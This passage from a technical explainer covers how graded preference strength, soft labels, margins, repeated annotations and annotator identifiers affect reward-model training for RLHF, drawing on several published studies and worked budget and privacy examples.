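$$L = -\log\sigma(\Delta - k)$$

where $\Delta$ is now the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected one's. The literature calls $k$ a margin, but "required lead" avoids confusion with the model margin. In an example from Lambert's book, an annotator gives the chosen answer 5 points and the rejected one 2, so the required lead is 3.

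A third option is to multiply the ordinary loss by the preference strength, so a pair with strength 3 counts as much as three pairs with strength 1. The table shows how strongly one pair pushes the two rewards apart under each loss.

| Loss | Push when the rewards are equal | Push when the chosen answer leads by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bare label | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Soft label of 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.20 |
| Required lead of 3 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
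| Weight of 3 | 1.50 | 0.14 |

The soft label starts to pull the rewards back together once the lead passes 1.1. A required lead keeps pushing them apart long after the model has learned the order, and a weight mostly speeds up learning at the start. If a developer doubts a label, a soft label is therefore a better choice than a small weight, because a small weight also pushes the rewards apart gently at first but never pulls them back together.

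The fourth use is to filter the training data. For Llama 3, annotators chose between "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "marginally better", and Meta trained both its reward model and its DPO model only on pairs rated at the top two levels. Pairs can also be filtered by agreement. If two annotators are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, they agree on 68% of pairs, and 94% of the labels they agree on are right. On near-ties, where each is right 55% of the time, they agree on about half of the pairs and are right on only 60% of those, so agreement between two annotators is weak evidence that the label on a near-tie is right.

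A developer who saves the graded verdict can switch between all four uses without collecting new labels.

### How well a required lead works

*Llama 2* compared reward models trained with and without the required lead. The lead made the helpfulness model more accurate on pairs with a clear difference, and a larger lead helped more. It also moved the scores towards two extremes, as expected from a loss that keeps pushing scores apart. According to Lambert's book, Meta removed the lead from the loss for Llama 3 because the improvement diminished with scale, and most developers reduce preference strength to chosen and rejected, though some others have used it in training.

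*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) tests a training loss in which the preferred answer must outscore the other by a margin that varies with an estimate of preference strength. Applying the margin to all the data improved the reward model. On the pairs with the strongest preferences, the margin alone brought only minor gains because the answers were already far apart. Training loss on these pairs fell quickly while the loss on new pairs rose, and soft labels slowed the fall. Combining the margin with soft labels worked particularly well on these pairs, even though the margin widens the gap between the scores and soft labels limit it.

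Numerical ratings also have a weakness, since two annotators can prefer the same answer but use the scale differently. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, propose to ask which of two preferences is stronger. An annotator who prefers A to both B and C would probably say that the preference over B is stronger. With $m_{AB}$ and $m_{AC}$ for the model margins on the two pairs, the loss for the stronger preference is then

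$$L = -\log\sigma\big(m_{AB} - \min(\max(m_{AC}, 0), 10)\big)$$

The margin on the weaker pair, A and C, becomes the required lead for the stronger pair, A and B. If both margins are 1, the push on A and B is 0.50 instead of 0.27. Training treats the required lead as a fixed number, because otherwise the model could lower the loss by reversing its preference between A and C. A slowly updated copy of the model computes the lead to keep it steady.

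They tested this with Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback, using the dataset's scores to decide which preference was stronger. One version drew pairs of preferences at random, so strong preferences were more often the stronger of the two. The other used every preference equally often. They measured win rates with UltraRM, a reward model.

| Training | Accuracy on new pairs | Win rate against plain DPO | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
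|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2% | – | 11.7% |
| Required lead of 1 for every pair | 71.2% | 54.9% | 11.7% |
| Required lead from the scores | 71.9% | 61.3% | 12.4% |
| Weight from the scores | 72.1% | 53.7% | 11.0% |
| Compared preferences, random | 71.1% | 62.4% | 14.2% |
| Compared preferences, equal use | 80.0% | 57.8% | 12.3% |

The random version wrote the best answers, but its win rate was within the error range of the version that took its required lead from the scores. The comparisons of preferences also had two advantages. They excluded cases where the two strengths were close, and there were 120,000 of them, twice the number of original pairs. The equal-use version predicted far more labels correctly, mainly on weak preferences, but wrote worse answers than the random version. Chittepu and colleagues suspect that it fitted the noise in weak preferences.

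In a smaller test with 5,000 pairs, GPT-4.1-mini compared the preferences. The resulting model beat plain DPO 65% of the time, compared with 58% when the required lead came from the scores. It showed no gain in accuracy on new pairs. No people took part, so neither experiment shows whether annotators find such comparisons easier than ratings.

In both tests, weighting by preference strength led to worse answers than requiring a lead based on the same scores, although weighting was slightly more accurate on new pairs. Chittepu and colleagues also cite work on HelpSteer2 in which weighting worked better than a required lead for reward models, so the best use of preference strength may depend on the training method.

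### Why finer labels can reduce noise

Liu, Pan and colleagues criticize Llama 3's filter for wasting labels that annotators had spent time on. They argue that finer labels are less noisy, provided that the average label for a pair equals the share of people who prefer the first answer. If that share is 80% and annotators can choose only 0 or 1, the label has a variance of $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$. If they can also choose 0.5, they can reach the same average by choosing 1 60% of the time and 0.5 otherwise, which lowers the variance to 0.06. With five levels, they can choose 0.75 in 80% of cases and 1 in the rest, and the variance falls to 0.01.

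All three scales have the same average loss in the long run, so the benefit of a finer scale appears when data is limited. In the paper's experiments, reward models were more accurate with finer scales, and including a certain share of ties helped. One of the scales gave the exact probability for each pair, so the researchers must have generated these labels from known probabilities instead of collecting them from people.

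With real annotators, the variance may not fall at all, because those who use only the ends of a five-level scale produce the same variance as a binary label. The condition on the average is also hard to meet. If every annotator slightly prefers A, 100% of them prefer A, but the average label is 0.75. To prevent this, Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the answer. Annotators then predict agreement instead of reporting how strongly they prefer an answer, so a developer who wants both measures has to ask two separate questions.

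### When binary labels rank better

Finer labels can also make a ranking worse. Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *When Less Is More*, study a simple counting method that adds up the votes for each item. A vote $k$ runs from $-K$ to $K$ without zero. Its sign gives the winner and its size gives the preference strength. In their model, the probability of a vote is

$$P(k) \propto e^{\phi(\operatorname{sign}(k)\,g)\, +\, \psi(k)}$$

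where $\phi$ depends on the quality gap and the winner, and $\psi$ only on the size of the vote. Once an annotator has chosen a winner, the stated strength says nothing more about the gap, and including it only adds noise.

Suppose 70% of people prefer A to C and everyone picks a strength from 1 to 4 at random. By a normal approximation, adding up 25 graded votes puts C ahead 2.5% of the time, compared with 1.5% for counting 25 binary votes. Xu and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, binary votes are always more accurate than graded votes when there are enough comparisons.

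The result reverses if preference strength depends on the size of the gap. If the people who prefer C use only strengths 1 and 2, while those who prefer A still use all four levels, the graded votes put C ahead less than 0.1% of the time. A developer can test which case applies by comparing the average strengths that the majority and the minority chose on pairs with several votes. If the model in *When Less Is More* is right, the two averages will be the same.

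The proof also requires a form without ties and many comparisons of the same items, whereas most preference datasets have one label per pair. The paper's test on real data used differences between MovieLens film ratings. Binary votes predicted other users' preferences better, especially for films with many comparisons. The paper did not test a reward model on language models' answers. Its result is a reason to be careful about adding up strengths, but not a good reason to leave them out of the record, because a developer can turn a graded label into a binary one but not the other way round.

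### Testing confidence against repeats

Before using stated confidence as a weight, a developer should check that it predicts something. Suppose annotators call themselves sure of half their choices and unsure of the rest, and that they repeat 84% of the sure choices and 58% of the unsure ones. If $R$ is the repeat rate and the two choices are independent, the share of usual choices minus the share of unusual ones is

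$$s = \sqrt{2R-1}$$

This gives 0.82 for sure choices and 0.40 for unsure ones. With these values as weights, an unsure choice counts about half as much as a sure one. If both groups had the same repeat rate, the weights would be equal and the developer could drop the confidence question from the form.

The same test works for preference strength and time taken, but a developer would need about 150 repeats in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 15 points, and more if each annotator contributes several. The three-day repeat test, which showed a difference of that size between strong and slight preferences, had 75 repeats in all.

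### What existing datasets record

The table lists what four collections of preference data record, with Skywork-Reward-V2 standing for the data behind a family of reward models.

| Dataset | Judgment | Who judges each pair | Additional information |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Winner or tie, with slight or significant strength | Four people | Individual labels, released later |
| HelpSteer2 | Score from 1 to 5 for each answer | Three to five people | Individual labels, released later |
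| PRISM | Score on a 100-point scale for each answer | The participant in the conversation | Model that wrote each answer, link to the participant |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Chosen and rejected answer | People for a small part, language models and reward models for the rest | Five attributes for some of the pairs |

MultiPref and HelpSteer2 first appeared with only one combined label per judgment task, which doesn't show whether annotators voted four to zero or three to one. Zhang and colleagues needed the individual labels for their study of diverging preferences, and later released them with the help of the datasets' creators. The original HelpSteer2 also left out the pairs with high disagreement, so anyone using it to study disagreement would have underestimated it.

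For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million existing preference pairs and had a language model record five things about some of them: the task category, how objective the preference is, how controversial it is, which qualities users want and how to judge that particular pair. People then checked a small set of labels and descriptions, known as the gold data. Language models labelled a larger set, the silver data, using similar gold pairs as examples.

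The team trained a reward model on the silver data, tested it on the gold data and looked for new pairs similar to those it got wrong. They retrieved up to eight pairs for each wrong prediction and one for each correct prediction made with 90% confidence. After eight rounds they had about a million pairs. They then processed the remaining millions automatically, keeping labels that agreed with the reward models and sending conflicts to language models.

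They also tested how much annotators gain from extra information. The scores are averages over reward-model benchmarks after one round of labelling.

| What annotators had | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 71.0 | – |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| The five attributes as well | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines and other tools | 74.2 | +3.2 |

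Each group of labels covered a different set of pairs, and the sets already differed by up to 0.6 points before relabelling, so the gain of 0.4 could be chance, but the gain of 3.2 is too large for that. The larger gain suggests that a record should note which tools the annotator had, perhaps in the guideline version, because a verdict on Ramaphosa and Zuma is more reliable from someone who looked up the president.

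The team also marked the pairs it rejected instead of deleting them, which made it possible to test adding some back with their labels reversed. This raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average from 85.8 to 88.6.

### A budget of 10,000 judgments

Second opinions and repeats use up judgments that could have gone to new pairs. Suppose a developer can pay for 10,000 judgments, two annotators disagree on the same pair 40% of the time, and an annotator who judges a pair again reverses the choice 30% of the time. The table compares three ways to divide the 10,000 judgments and gives a 95% interval for each rate.

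| Design | Different pairs | Disagreement rate | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label per pair | 10,000 | Unknown | Unknown |
| One label per pair, with a second annotator and a repeat for 1,000 pairs | 8,000 | 40% ± 3.0 | 30% ± 2.8 |
| Three annotators for every pair | 3,333 | 40% ± 1.7 or better | Unknown |

The mixed design gives up a fifth of the pairs and some variety of prompts. In the Bradley-Terry model, a second annotator's label carries as much information as any other, so only the 1,000 repeats might be wasted, and the errors in the estimated reward weights grow by about 5%. They would grow by about 12% if all the extra judgments were useless for training.

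The developer learns that about 10 of the 40 points of disagreement, give or take about 4, come from lasting differences between people. Single anonymous labels could not show this, however many the developer collected. The intervals apply to the whole dataset and would be more than twice as wide for a type of prompt with only 200 of the 1,000 pairs.

The repeats also make it possible to weight labels by confidence. With $s$ for the surplus of usual choices in each group, as above, the best weights make a dataset as informative at the start of training as one that is larger by a factor of

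$$\frac{\text{average of } s^2}{(\text{average of } s)^2} = \frac{0.42}{0.375} = 1.12$$

The 9,000 judgments that are not repeats are then worth about 10,100 unweighted ones, which roughly offsets the judgments used for repeats. But if asking about confidence adds five seconds to a one-minute judgment, annotators complete only 9,200 judgments in the same hours. After subtracting the repeats and applying the weights, those are also worth about 9,200 unweighted judgments. A later batch without repeats would be worth about 10,300. That 3% gain is small, so repeats are worth paying for mainly because they can reveal a bad question or careless annotators before the developer buys the next batch.

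The developer should choose the 1,000 pairs at random before annotation starts. If the developer repeats only the pairs on which annotators were unsure, the reversal rate will not represent the whole dataset. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend small sets of repeats as an affordable check, and consider the minimum useful number an open question.

### The privacy cost of identifiers

A pseudonym replaces the annotator's name but still links all of that person's choices. Those choices may include judgments about politics, religion and illness, and the annotator's comments may contain personal details. Someone who recognizes the annotator from one comment can then read all the others.

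Demographic data makes annotators easier to recognise. PRISM averaged 20 participants from each of 75 countries. A dataset of that size that listed each person's country, gender (in two categories) and age (in six bands) would have 900 combinations, with an average of fewer than two people in each. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, pseudonymous records still count as personal data for anyone who can link them to a person.

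Developers can reduce the risk by giving each annotator a new random identifier in every dataset, storing the list of names separately and deleting it after the last payment. They can also publish ages and countries only in broad groups, and check comments before release.

Removing the identifiers altogether protects annotators better but limits what others can do with the data. Zhang and colleagues released individual labels without annotator identifiers, which are enough to measure disagreement on each pair. But other researchers estimating the reliability of HelpSteer2's annotators had to treat the first label on every pair as if it came from the same person. A developer who keeps the identifiers private can still publish repeat rates and summaries of each annotator's accuracy, but outsiders can't use the data to learn what individual users prefer.
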